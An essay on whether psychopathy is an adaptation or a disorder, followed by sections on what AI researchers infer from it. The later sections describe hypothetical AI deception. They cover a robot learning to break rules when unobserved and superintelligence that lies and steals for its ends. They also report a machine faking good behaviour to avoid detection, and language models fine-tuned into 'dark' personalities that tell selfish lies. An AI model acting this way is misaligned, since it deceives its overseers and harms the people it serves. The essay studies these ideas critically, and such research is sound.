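In the 1970s, John Maynard Smith and George Price worked out how two ways of behaving can coexist. In their hawk-dove model, pairs of animals compete for a prize worth *V*. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injury reduces its payoff by *C*. Two hawks are equally matched, so each wins half the time. A dove retreats from a hawk and shares the prize with another dove. The table gives the average payoffs, which represent effects on reproduction.

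| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk's payoff | (*V* − *C*)/2 | *V* |
| Dove's payoff | 0 | *V*/2 |

If a share *p* of the population are hawks, a hawk's average payoff is *p*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *p*)*V*, and a dove's is (1 − *p*)*V*/2. The two are equal when *p* = *V*/*C*, as long as the harm from an injury (*C*) is greater than the value of the prize (*V*). If *V* is 10 and *C* is 40, the population settles at 25% hawks.

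Hawks settle at 1% of the population, roughly the share of adults who are psychopaths, only if an injury does a hundred times as much harm as the prize does good. Suppose the prize is worth 10 points and an injury takes away 1,000. When only 0.5% of the population are hawks, they average about 7.5 points and doves about 5, so the share of hawks grows. At 2%, hawks average about −0.1 and doves 4.9, so the share of hawks shrinks.

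A ratio of a hundred to one is plausible for a potentially fatal fight over a meal, but less plausible for contests over mates, where the prize itself has a large effect on reproduction. However, psychopaths lie more often than they fight, and a cheat's main risk may be expulsion from the group. A model of cheating would have its own formula, so the hundredfold ratio does not refute Mealey. It does show how quickly cheating would have to lose its advantage for cheats to remain so rare.

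In the model, a ruthless minority can persist without any of its members being defective. The model can't show that psychopaths are such a minority, because we can get any percentage we like by choosing *V* and *C*. The population would also be in balance if every animal fought like a hawk in 1% of its contests, so the same mathematics could describe ordinary people who are occasionally ruthless. Another doubt, raised by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, is that a cheat in a small band might soon have been found out even when cheats were rare, because people who live and work together for years learn one another's characters.

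Tooby and Cosmides set three tests for the claim that a personality type is an adaptation. Several traits must vary together, the combination must look designed to solve a particular problem, and its reproductive advantage must shrink as it becomes more common, so that its frequency settles at the level we observe. In 1990 they knew of no personality trait that had passed all three tests.

Psychopathy passes the first test reasonably well, since the two halves of Hare's checklist are correlated. Its results on the second are mixed, because charm, lying and a lack of remorse would help a cheat, but impulsiveness and a habit of wrecking one's own plans would not. Nobody has measured the payoffs that the third test requires, and even the share of psychopaths in the population is uncertain.

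### What twins can tell us

Twin studies show that genes contribute to psychopathic traits. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. If identical twins' scores correlate at 0.50 and fraternal twins' at 0.28, doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.44, meaning that genetic differences account for about 44% of the variation in scores in the population studied. The calculation assumes, among other things, that identical twins' environments are no more alike than fraternal twins' in ways that affect the trait.

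In 2005 Essi Viding and her colleagues analyzed teachers' ratings of about 3,700 pairs of seven-year-old twins. Genes accounted for about two-thirds of the difference between extremely callous children and the rest. For serious misconduct, the figure was about 81% among children who were also callous and 30% among those who were not. This is good evidence that misconduct has different causes in the two groups.

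All the accounts of psychopathy are compatible with high heritability. A harmful mutation, a switch for a cheating strategy and many genes with small effects would all make relatives resemble one another. *Notes on Psychopathy* quotes a book by Blair and his colleagues, who say they assume "genetic anomalies" are the fundamental cause. Twin studies show that genes matter, but not whether those genes are anomalous.

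High heritability is not evidence of an adaptation either. Having two legs is an adaptation with almost no heritability, because nearly everyone's genes specify two. Tooby and Cosmides thought most heritable differences in personality were by-products, especially of the body's defence against disease. They imagined three houses with the same layout, one built of wood, one of brick and one of stone. Termites from the wooden house cannot eat the other two. People's proteins may similarly differ because variety makes it harder for germs to spread, and these differences may have small accidental effects on temperament.

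A trait can be heritable even when everyone has the same mechanism behind it. If all people followed the rule "be aggressive when it works", strong people would be more aggressive than weak ones, and aggression would be heritable because strength is. Genes might affect callousness in a similarly indirect way.

The number of genes involved would be more informative. If a simple genetic switch caused psychopathy, geneticists should find one gene with a large effect, and they have not found one. We would expect many genes with small effects if psychopathy were an extreme of ordinary variation, though rare harmful mutations could still cause it in some families.

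### Left-handedness as a clue

Another approach is to look for signs that psychopathic people's brains developed abnormally. Left-handedness and mixed-handedness are somewhat more common after difficult births and in several mental disorders. Pullman and colleagues reasoned that if psychopathy results from disturbed development, right-handedness should be less common among psychopaths than among other people. They also reasoned that if psychopathy is an adaptation, right-handedness should be as common among psychopaths outside prison as among other people.

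The meta-analysis pooled 16 comparisons covering 1,818 people. In the table, a positive difference means the more psychopathic group was less often right-handed. On the same scale, the difference between people with schizophrenia and healthy people is 0.24. If 11% of healthy people were not right-handed, a difference of that size would mean that about 16% of people with schizophrenia were not right-handed.

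| Setting | People | Estimated difference | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 757 | 0.01 | −0.24 to 0.26 |
| Offenders | 966 | 0.09 | −0.05 to 0.23 |
| Mental health patients | 95 | −0.10 | −0.80 to 0.61 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Pullman and colleagues conclude that they found no support for the disorder account. But the community results are also compatible with a difference as large as the one in schizophrenia. The estimate of 0.01 comes from an analysis that reduced the influence of one large study. Without that adjustment, the estimate is 0.14, with a range from −0.04 to 0.32.

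The results for offenders fit the adaptation account poorly. Pullman and colleagues reasoned that if psychopaths are healthy, as that account holds, they should be more right-handed than other prisoners, many of whom have mental illnesses or a history of disturbed development. If psychopathy is a disorder, they expected no difference between the groups, and they found none.

They find some support for the adaptation account in the two halves of the checklist. Offenders with more interpersonal and emotional traits tended to be more right-handed, with a difference of −0.27. But this result appears only after they remove one study as an outlier, and that study supplied 420 of the 626 men. With that study included, the difference is 0.10 in the opposite direction. Neither difference is statistically significant.

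Handedness may also be a poor clue to whether psychopathy is a disorder. *Handedness in Mental and Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (Packheiser, Borawski and colleagues, 2025) combined earlier meta-analyses to measure how strongly handedness is linked to various conditions. It used 402 datasets on more than 202,000 people, according to PsyPost's *Non-right-handedness is more common across multiple mental health conditions*. Such a link helps researchers only if the disorder disturbs development in a way that affects handedness. A fault that affects only how someone responds to other people's distress might not change handedness.

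### Sparing relatives and having children

Researchers have also studied whom psychopathic offenders attack. Full siblings share on average half of the genes that vary between people, so a man who kills his brother reduces the number of copies of his own genes in later generations. Natural selection should therefore favour cheats who exploit strangers but spare their families, while a general breakdown of restraint should endanger relatives too.

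Krupp, Sewall and colleagues (2013), in *Psychopathy, adaptation, and disorder*, defend their earlier finding that psychopathy was associated with less violence against genetic relatives. They interpret this as favouritism towards kin and as evidence for an evolved strategy.

The same pattern could arise without any favouritism. Psychopathic offenders commit more robberies and other crimes for gain, and most people with something worth stealing are strangers. Relatives make up half the victims of a man who attacks two relatives and two strangers, but only a fifth of the victims of a man who attacks two relatives and eight strangers, even though the second man has treated his family no better. Some psychopathic men may also see little of their relatives. A better test would compare how often men harm relatives and strangers when the opportunities and potential gains are similar.

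Pullman and colleagues add that people with higher psychopathy scores have more children, while people with serious mental disorders tend to have fewer. This fits the adaptation account, though the checklist includes promiscuity and many short marriages, which tend to produce children whatever their cause. Evolutionary success also depended on how many children survived to have their own, in societies without contraception or prisons. A father who abandoned his children may have lost more of them than he gained by having several partners.

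### The far end of ordinary variation

Byrnes is mildly sceptical that evolution maintained psychopathy as a strategy, and has seen no good evidence that it did. He points out that psychopathy is about as common as schizophrenia and profound autism, which seem unlikely to have helped hunter-gatherers. He thinks selection may instead have maintained variety in many ordinary personality traits, such as boldness, and that a child occasionally inherits an extreme combination of them that helps nobody, including the child.

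Such combinations could arise by chance, without selection favouring them or any single part being broken. Suppose concern, fear and self-control vary independently, and people seem psychopathic if they are in the lowest fifth on all three. Then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8% of people, would qualify, which is close to the usual estimates. But the figure depends on the cut-off, just as the share of hawks depends on *V* and *C*. Choosing the lowest tenth would give 0.1%.

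The evidence that psychopathic traits form a continuum fits Byrnes's account but doesn't prove it. The account also explains why psychopaths often do badly for themselves. A chance combination need not work at all, whereas a strategy that natural selection had refined should work fairly well, at least in the conditions where it evolved.

### Can an extreme be a disorder?

The philosopher Jerome Wakefield defines a mental disorder as a harmful dysfunction, meaning that a mechanism fails to do what natural selection designed it to do and the failure is harmful by the standards of the person's society. Under this definition, a skilled burglar harms people without having a disorder, and a failure that causes no harm is not a disorder either.

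Thomas Nadelhoffer and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that psychopathy is a disorder on any plausible definition, because of the abnormalities that go with it. Marko Jurjako replied in a 2019 article that the available evidence suggests it is not a disorder on Wakefield's definition, which requires a harmful dysfunction. A brain can be unusual without malfunctioning. London taxi drivers, for example, have unusual hippocampi because they have learned the city's streets.

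Jurjako is right that an abnormality is not enough to show a dysfunction, but his conclusion is hard to establish with the evidence we have. Suppose people have Blair's violence inhibition mechanism, and it evolved to stop an attack when the victim shows distress. If a man's mechanism doesn't respond because it is damaged, he has a dysfunction, even if he benefits from it. If natural selection favoured a weak response in some people, he may not have a dysfunction. We would observe the same callous behaviour in both cases, so we would need to know the mechanism's evolutionary history to tell them apart.

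An extreme of normal variation can also be a dysfunction. Kidney function varies continuously, but below a certain level it cannot keep a person alive. Pullman and colleagues accept that extreme psychopathy is almost certainly dysfunctional and claim only that the typical form may be an adaptation. A man who scores 38 on Hare's checklist might therefore have a disorder even if most people with milder traits are healthy.

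### Is there one human value system?

People's values differ partly because of their genes, and not only in how callous they are. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argues that such differences undermine the idea of a single human value system. He cites twin studies of political, religious and moral attitudes, and evidence that the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise as people grow up. Laura Koenig and others studied adult male twins and found that heritability was 44% for the men's current religiousness but only 12% for how religious they remembered being as children. We would expect heritability to fall with age if upbringing gradually replaced whatever people inherited.

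Byrnes agrees that genes influence values but thinks the route may be indirect. A girl might have a temperament suited to authoritarian politics but grow up without hearing any arguments for them. As an adult, she might meet more people, read more books, and find those arguments persuasive. Her politics would then be partly heritable, even though no gene specified a political opinion.

Heritability also cannot show how much people have in common, because it measures only the share of variation between them that is due to genetic differences. If everyone's concern for others were between 60 and 90 on a scale of 100, and genes accounted for half the variation, heritability would be 50% even though nobody lacked concern.

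Even so, small differences can matter a lot when values conflict. Two people might both care about freedom and safety, but one weights them 60 to 40 and the other 40 to 60. They have the same motives, yet they could vote against each other all their lives. Miller is right that no single ranking represents them both, but Tooby and Cosmides could still be right that the same psychological mechanisms produced both rankings.

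Psychopathy is a hard case for that compromise, because a weight can be so low that it doesn't affect what a person does. Tooby and Cosmides held that someone who never becomes afraid of snakes still has the mechanism for that fear, but its threshold is so high that nothing has triggered it. We could describe a callous man's concern for others the same way, but then we could predict little about anyone's behavior from the claim that everyone has the mechanism.

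We would learn more if researchers found something that reliably made psychopathic people care about others. Asking psychopathic offenders to empathise made their brain responses more normal, but nobody has shown that it made them care. If living with a child or depending on a friend did make them care, their threshold for concern would probably be unusually high. If nothing did, we would have more reason to think that their mechanism for concern was broken or had never developed.

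## What has been inferred about artificial minds?

Someone who never developed concern for others still has a human brain and, usually, a human upbringing, but an artificial mind need not have either. Some writers on AI have therefore used psychopathy to guess how an intelligent machine might behave if nobody gave it a reason to care about people.

### Branwen's question

In 2012, Branwen imagined psychopaths as healthy, effective, normally raised people who are amoral. If this is accurate, human genes and a human family are not enough to make a person kind, and we would have little reason to expect kindness from a machine that shared far less with us.

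Whether psychopaths are healthy is still disputed, and "amoral" is too strong for people who mostly judge right and wrong as others do. They are destructive, but it is doubtful that they are effective, since many keep going back to prison. *Notes on Psychopathy* quotes a study of 299 released offenders, in which 65% of the psychopathic ones were convicted again within three years, compared with 25% of the others.

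Researchers can't find the effective ones by studying prisoners, though. In the same notes, Blair and his colleagues point out that richer and more intelligent people commit fewer antisocial acts, but neither wealth nor intelligence is related to the emotional half of Hare's checklist. They therefore expect some well-off people to have the same emotional deficit without the criminal behavior. Such people would fit Branwen's supposition much better, but this is a prediction about people researchers have hardly studied.

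The claim about upbringing has better support. Parents who encourage empathy make antisocial behaviour less likely in most children, but a 1997 study found no such benefit in children with the emotional traits of psychopathy.

Branwen also thought psychopaths showed that some minds resist every attempt to change them. He quotes a study of 278 offenders in which treatment made no difference to reconvictions overall. But among those with high Factor 1 scores, 86% of the treated offenders reoffended, compared with 59% of the untreated. The gap is large, but it concerns one subgroup, and the treated offenders may have been more likely to reoffend to begin with. Reconviction is also an indirect measure of values, since a man could come to care about his children and still steal.

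A single callous person of normal intelligence from an ordinary home refutes the idea that intelligence and human company always produce concern for others. But such a case doesn't show how likely a machine is to be kind. About 99% of adults are not psychopaths, so if humans were our only evidence, we might conclude that concern for others is robust. Branwen's term "fragility" can mean that a value is easily lost or that a great deal goes wrong once it is lost, and psychopathy is better evidence for the second.

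### Byrnes's social rewards

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes offers a theory of what the missing ingredient is. He treats the brain as a reinforcement learning system, which learns to repeat whatever earns it a reward signal. Eating when hungry produces a positive signal, and pain produces a negative one. He proposes that a circuit centred on the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, also produces social rewards, which depend on whether we see someone as a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about us.

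| | The other person is not thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: I want her to be happy | Approval Reward: I want her to think well of me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I want him to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight |

The circuit is hypothetical, and Byrnes coined the four names. He thinks Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward are the most important for morality. Sympathy Reward makes a friend's suffering unpleasant, which motivates people to help her but also to look away, decide that she is really fine, or stop seeing her as a person. He thinks one reason people don't look away more often is that they like to imagine others admiring their compassion.

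These rewards can come from thoughts alone. A person who sees a large spider doesn't relax when he shuts his eyes, because knowing that the spider is there is unpleasant too. Similarly, a woman who returns a lost wallet may enjoy imagining what her friends would think, even if they never find out. According to Byrnes, this is how people come to take pride in following rules when nobody is watching.

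In most artificial reinforcement learning, the reward depends on what the system does, not on what it is thinking. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes imagines a person who secretly presses a reward button whenever they notice a robot following the rules. He thinks the robot would learn to want to be noticed following the rules, and would break them whenever it could do so without being seen. He also thinks a capable machine without Approval Reward would treat people the way it would treat a car engine, as complicated mechanisms to use for its own ends.

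### Do psychopaths fit the theory?

In a comment on *6 reasons*, Byrnes says that sociopathy basically results from very weak Approval Reward and Sympathy Reward. He uses "sociopath" much as others use "psychopath". He expects one central type of sociopath to care little about prestige, though some may still seek dominance, which he attributes to a separate drive.

Schmauk's 1970 experiment supports Byrnes, because the psychopathic men in it were poor at learning to avoid disapproval but normal at learning to avoid losing money. The survey by Foulkes and colleagues does not support him, because it found that people with more psychopathic traits enjoyed admiration about as much as others did. Presumably few of them were psychopaths, so the survey may have missed the type Byrnes has in mind.

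Byrnes also uses psychopaths as evidence that the wish to be liked is innate. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he observes that people, including some psychopaths, differ in how much they want to be liked, much as they differ in sensitivity to pain. He would expect less variation in a learned strategy, since nearly everyone learns to scratch an itch with their fingernails. But learned skills such as swimming and speaking Portuguese also vary widely between people, so variation alone is weak evidence that a drive is innate. The twin studies of callous children are better evidence, though genes could affect the wish to be liked indirectly.

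Byrnes argues that a machine without social drives could be callous without being incompetent, even though psychopaths tend to ruin their own plans. He attributes the laziness and impulsivity of sociopaths to chronically low bodily arousal, which leaves them bored and looking for thrills. A machine wouldn't have this problem just because it lacked concern for people.

Byrnes's theory also suggests a second explanation, which leads to the same conclusion. He thinks people keep to long-term plans mostly because doing so feels good now. For example, a man saving for a car enjoys telling his friends about it, or imagining that he does. Someone who got little pleasure from approval would lack this motivation, and might end up like the would-be lawyer who never studies. A machine that could plan years ahead without encouragement at each step would not have this problem.

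Byrnes thinks evolution made people want approval for its own sake because human planning is often too weak to replace an immediate motive. For example, it often fails to replace pain in people who, like Miss C., cannot feel it. A machine that planned better could seek approval only when it was useful. This seems right, but it means that human psychopathy is not evidence about how such a machine would behave. If psychopaths differ from the machine in planning, arousal and much else, predictions about its behavior have to be based on how engineers would build it.

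### Which machines would lack social rewards?

Byrnes expects the most capable future systems to learn mainly by reinforcement. He says that they will have nothing like Approval Reward unless programmers write it in, and that nobody yet knows how to do this. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he predicts that artificial superintelligence will by default lie and steal whenever that serves its ends, without caring who lives or dies.

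The language models behind today's chatbots, by contrast, learn largely by imitating human writing, and Byrnes grants that they often behave as if they had Approval Reward. He takes no side on whether this would last as they became more powerful, because he doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level intelligence. A reader of the essay suggests that an optimist could expect them to keep human-like goals even after a lot of reinforcement learning, because they started from imitation. This leaves an important gap in Byrnes's argument for anyone who expects more of language models than he does.

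Giving a machine human social drives might not make it safe. Byrnes thinks Sympathy Reward alone could lead a powerful machine to strap everyone to a table on a heroin drip, because that would make them feel wonderful. In people, Approval Reward counters this by making us want to respect other people's preferences. But these drives develop in a human body, over a human childhood, among people of roughly equal power, and Byrnes warns that they might work differently in a machine.

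### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, two AI alignment researchers, also look to people for evidence about how a mind comes to value things. Their shard theory starts from the premise that genes cannot attach fear directly to a learned concept such as death, because each brain learns that concept for itself and probably stores it in a different pattern of connections. They infer that genes supply fairly simple rewards and a way of learning, and that most values develop from experience.

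A baby who enjoys drinking juice becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to the juice. Over time he acquires a "shard", an influence on his decisions that becomes active when juice is available and favours plans for getting it. Other shards favour pleasing his mother or playing with a friend, and what he does depends on how they compete. Turner points out that people are the only general intelligences known to develop values compatible with human ones, so anyone who wants to produce such values should study how people develop them.

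One critic replied that people stay cooperative because others can reward and punish them, and that this would not restrain a much more powerful being. Turner answered that other people's power matters only through the reward signals their reactions produce in the brain, and that engineers could try to supply good signals in another way. This is a fair reply about how values form, but engineers would still have to recognise good behaviour in a system that might be deceiving them.

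Byrnes finds shard theory and other existing accounts of why people are not ruthless "wrong, handwavy, or otherwise unsatisfying". He puts more weight on particular innate social rewards, and thinks a learned desire fades if nothing keeps rewarding it. Some children in ordinary homes are callous, which suggests that experience is not enough to make a child care about others without the right inner response to it. But this doesn't show whether that response comes from a special social circuit, as Byrnes proposes, or from something more general. Pope and Turner could say that a callous child has different rewards and therefore grows different shards.

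Another reader thought human psychopaths offered some hope of detecting bad motives in machines, because perfect psychopaths don't seem to exist. He argued that even intelligent people without real concern for others give themselves away in small matters, although they could behave well 99.9% of the time and deceive only when the stakes were highest. But someone who did behave that way would seldom be caught, and researchers who study psychopaths mostly study those who have been caught. The reader added that a sufficiently capable machine might be able to fake everything.

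### Berg on learning from punishment

In 2022 the AI researcher Cameron Berg drew more specific advice from laboratory experiments. He attributed social and emotional detachment, one half of Hare's checklist, to a failure to take other people's perspectives automatically, citing Drayton's experiment with the dots. He attributed antisocial behaviour, the other half, to a failure to learn from punishment.

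For the second fault, Berg relied on a 2004 experiment by Blair and his colleagues. Eight numbers appeared on a screen ten times each, and participants chose whether to press a key. Pressing won between 1 and 2,000 points for four of the numbers and lost the same amounts for the other four. Psychopathic participants learned to press for the winning numbers as well as others did, but they pressed more often for the losing ones, and larger losses did not reduce their errors.

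Berg concluded that engineers should build AI systems that cannot act without first predicting how the action would affect people and taking that prediction into account. Berg also concluded that engineers should make sure these systems learn from punishment as well as reward.

Byrnes objected to words such as "deficit". He said that he doesn't enjoy frightening films, but that this doesn't mean anything in his brain is broken. Similarly, a psychopathic player may learn perfectly well from losing points but not find it unpleasant, or may enjoy pressing the key.

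A simple learning rule shows the difference. After each loss, a player moves his expectation, *V*, part of the way towards how bad the loss felt, *r*. The new *V* is *V* + *a*(*r* − *V*), where *a* is how fast he learns. In the table, *V* starts at zero for all three players.

| Player | *r* | *a* | *V* after 10 losses | *V* after 100 losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −10 | 0.3 | −9.7 | −10.0 |
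| Learns slowly from losses | −10 | 0.05 | −4.0 | −9.9 |
| Barely minds losing | −1 | 0.3 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

After ten losses, the slow learner and the player who barely minds losing both look worse than the first player at learning from punishment. After a hundred, the slow learner has caught up, but the player who barely minds losing never will. Blair's experiment stopped at ten losses, so its results can't distinguish the two. Neither slow learning nor caring little about losses easily explains why larger losses deterred psychopathic players no better than small ones, because losing 2,000 points should usually feel worse than losing one, even to someone who cares little.

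Newman's experiments suggest that neither explanation is complete, since psychopathic men learned normally when they could only lose money and stopped gambling sooner when they were forced to pause. Byrnes predicted that a psychopath raised entirely with rewards and no punishments would still be a psychopath, arguing that most people's wish for their children not to suffer does not come from having been told off.

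The distinction affects what engineers should change in a machine, because more training would help a slow learner but not a system whose penalties were too small. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers set penalties as negative numbers in the same reward function as positive rewards. Berg admitted that it was not obvious how his advice applied to such systems, and expected the advice to matter more for future systems that pursued many goals over a lifetime.

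His advice about perspective has a different weakness. In one of his examples, a person predicts that an insult would make someone sad and so keeps quiet. A bully could make equal use of that prediction. The person in the example holds back because they consider it bad to make people sad, and automatically taking other people's perspectives does not supply that value.

### Dark personalities in language models

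Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, tried to create something like psychopathy in machines. A "model organism" here is an AI system that researchers make misbehave so that they can study it safely. The Dark Triad consists of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a tendency towards calculated manipulation).

The researchers first gave questionnaires, games and moral dilemmas to 318 people online. People with lower emotional empathy scores tended to score higher on psychopathy, and a statistical model using such measures predicted about half the variation in psychopathy among people whose data had not been used to build it. The equivalent model for narcissism did worse than guessing the average for everyone, so its finding that narcissistic people told more lies deserves little weight. According to the paper's summary, pleasure in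 others' pain is the central link between the three traits, but a lack of compassion scored higher in the paper's network analysis.

They then fine-tuned seven language models, which means they trained the finished models a little further on new examples. Each example paired an item from a personality questionnaire with the most extreme answer for the trait. There were only 36 items for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and 64 for psychopathy, and OpenAI's rules excluded 20 of the psychopathy items for its own models. Half the answers agreed with the item and half disagreed, so a model could not succeed just by agreeing with everything. The researchers also trained "light" versions on the opposite answers.

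| Measure | Untrained | Trained on psychopathy | Trained on Machiavellianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy (1 to 5) | 2.16 | 3.58 | 3.86 |
| Machiavellianism (1 to 5) | 2.73 | 3.96 | 4.22 |
| Accepts harm that most moral theories reject | 22% | 50% | 54% |
| Accepts harm for a greater good | 50% | 71% | 71% |
| Selfish lies, out of three chances | 1.03 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

The new questionnaire shared no items with the training examples, so the models had not simply memorised their answers. The changes were large for so little training, which is a practical concern for anyone who lets customers fine-tune a model.

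The claim that the models "mirror" particular human personalities is weaker. Models trained on Machiavellianism scored higher for psychopathy than those trained on psychopathy, and every model trained on a dark trait had its own highest score on Machiavellianism. The training seems to have produced one generally nasty character more than three distinct ones. In the human sample, answers to the dilemmas did not help predict psychopathy once empathy was known, yet the models trained on psychopathy became much more likely to accept harm.

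Some of the changes may reflect random answering rather than a character. The models trained on psychopathy told an average of 1.53 lies across three questions, with a standard deviation of 0.84. Answering at random would produce an average of 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.87. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuned models had become worse at following instructions. But random answering can't explain the rise from 50% to 71% for harm that serves a greater good, or the high Machiavellianism scores.

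Even a perfect match between the profiles would not show that people and models share a mechanism. In people, callous attitudes may go together because distress moves some people less than others. Language models may have learned from human writing which attitudes go together, and could then infer a callous character's other attitudes from a few lines of dialogue, as a novelist can. A model could therefore reproduce the pattern without having any response to distress that training might weaken, much as people with Williams syndrome reach normal scores on face recognition through a different process.

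The researchers did not look inside the models, and they leave the mechanism to later work. That work could, for example, find a pattern of internal activity that changed with the training, reverse that change, and see whether the lying and the acceptance of harm disappeared together. This would show how the model produced the profile, but the profile could still have a different cause in humans.

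Jonas Kaplan, one of the researchers, works at USC Dornsife. A news article from the college calls chatbots' sympathetic replies "fundamentally sociopathic" because the systems predict what people feel and respond suitably without feeling anything. A system would be dangerous if it accurately predicted someone's distress and gave it no weight in deciding what to do, but an absence of feeling is not enough to make it dangerous.

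### Values that survive reflection

Suppose engineers solved all these problems and could make an AI pursue any values they chose. Many proposals would have it pursue human values, often in an improved form, such as what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. David Althaus, who works on preventing extreme future suffering, worries that some people's values would still be terrible even then.

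Althaus is concerned with people who have malevolent traits, such as psychopathy or sadism, and people who hold fanatical beliefs that forbid doubt. He considers both worse than ordinary selfishness because they may refuse to reconsider and may want suffering for its own sake. A selfish person will often accept a bargain that spares others if it means giving up little, but someone who wants others to suffer has less reason to accept. In a pilot survey, he found that 22% of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish sinners.

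Althaus acknowledges that some people with malevolent traits would get rid of them if they could. Others regard empathy as a weakness. Nobody has shown how many psychopathic people belong to each group, or what either group would want after years of careful thought. Those who enjoy cruelty more than most people do may still prefer kindness.

Byrnes's theory somewhat supports the worry. He thinks reflection changes people largely because they want to have desires that their friends and heroes would admire. Someone with little Approval Reward might reflect for years and only get better at pursuing what he already wanted. If Byrnes is wrong, and people can reason their way to concern for others without Approval Reward, reflection might help.

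How much this matters depends on how an AI would combine people's values. If it gave everyone's wishes equal weight, the few who wanted others to suffer would usually lose. If it gave everyone an equal share of the world's resources to use as they liked, and one person in a hundred was cruel, cruel people would control 1% of those resources and could still cause immense suffering. If it obeyed a single ruler, that ruler's character would matter more than the average of everyone's values.

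Miller's objection that people's values differ partly for genetic reasons applies here too, because there may be no single set of human values for an AI to adopt. Designers could tell the AI to ignore any wish for others to suffer, and most people would probably approve. But cruel people's values are also human values, so the designers would be deciding for themselves which human values should count.
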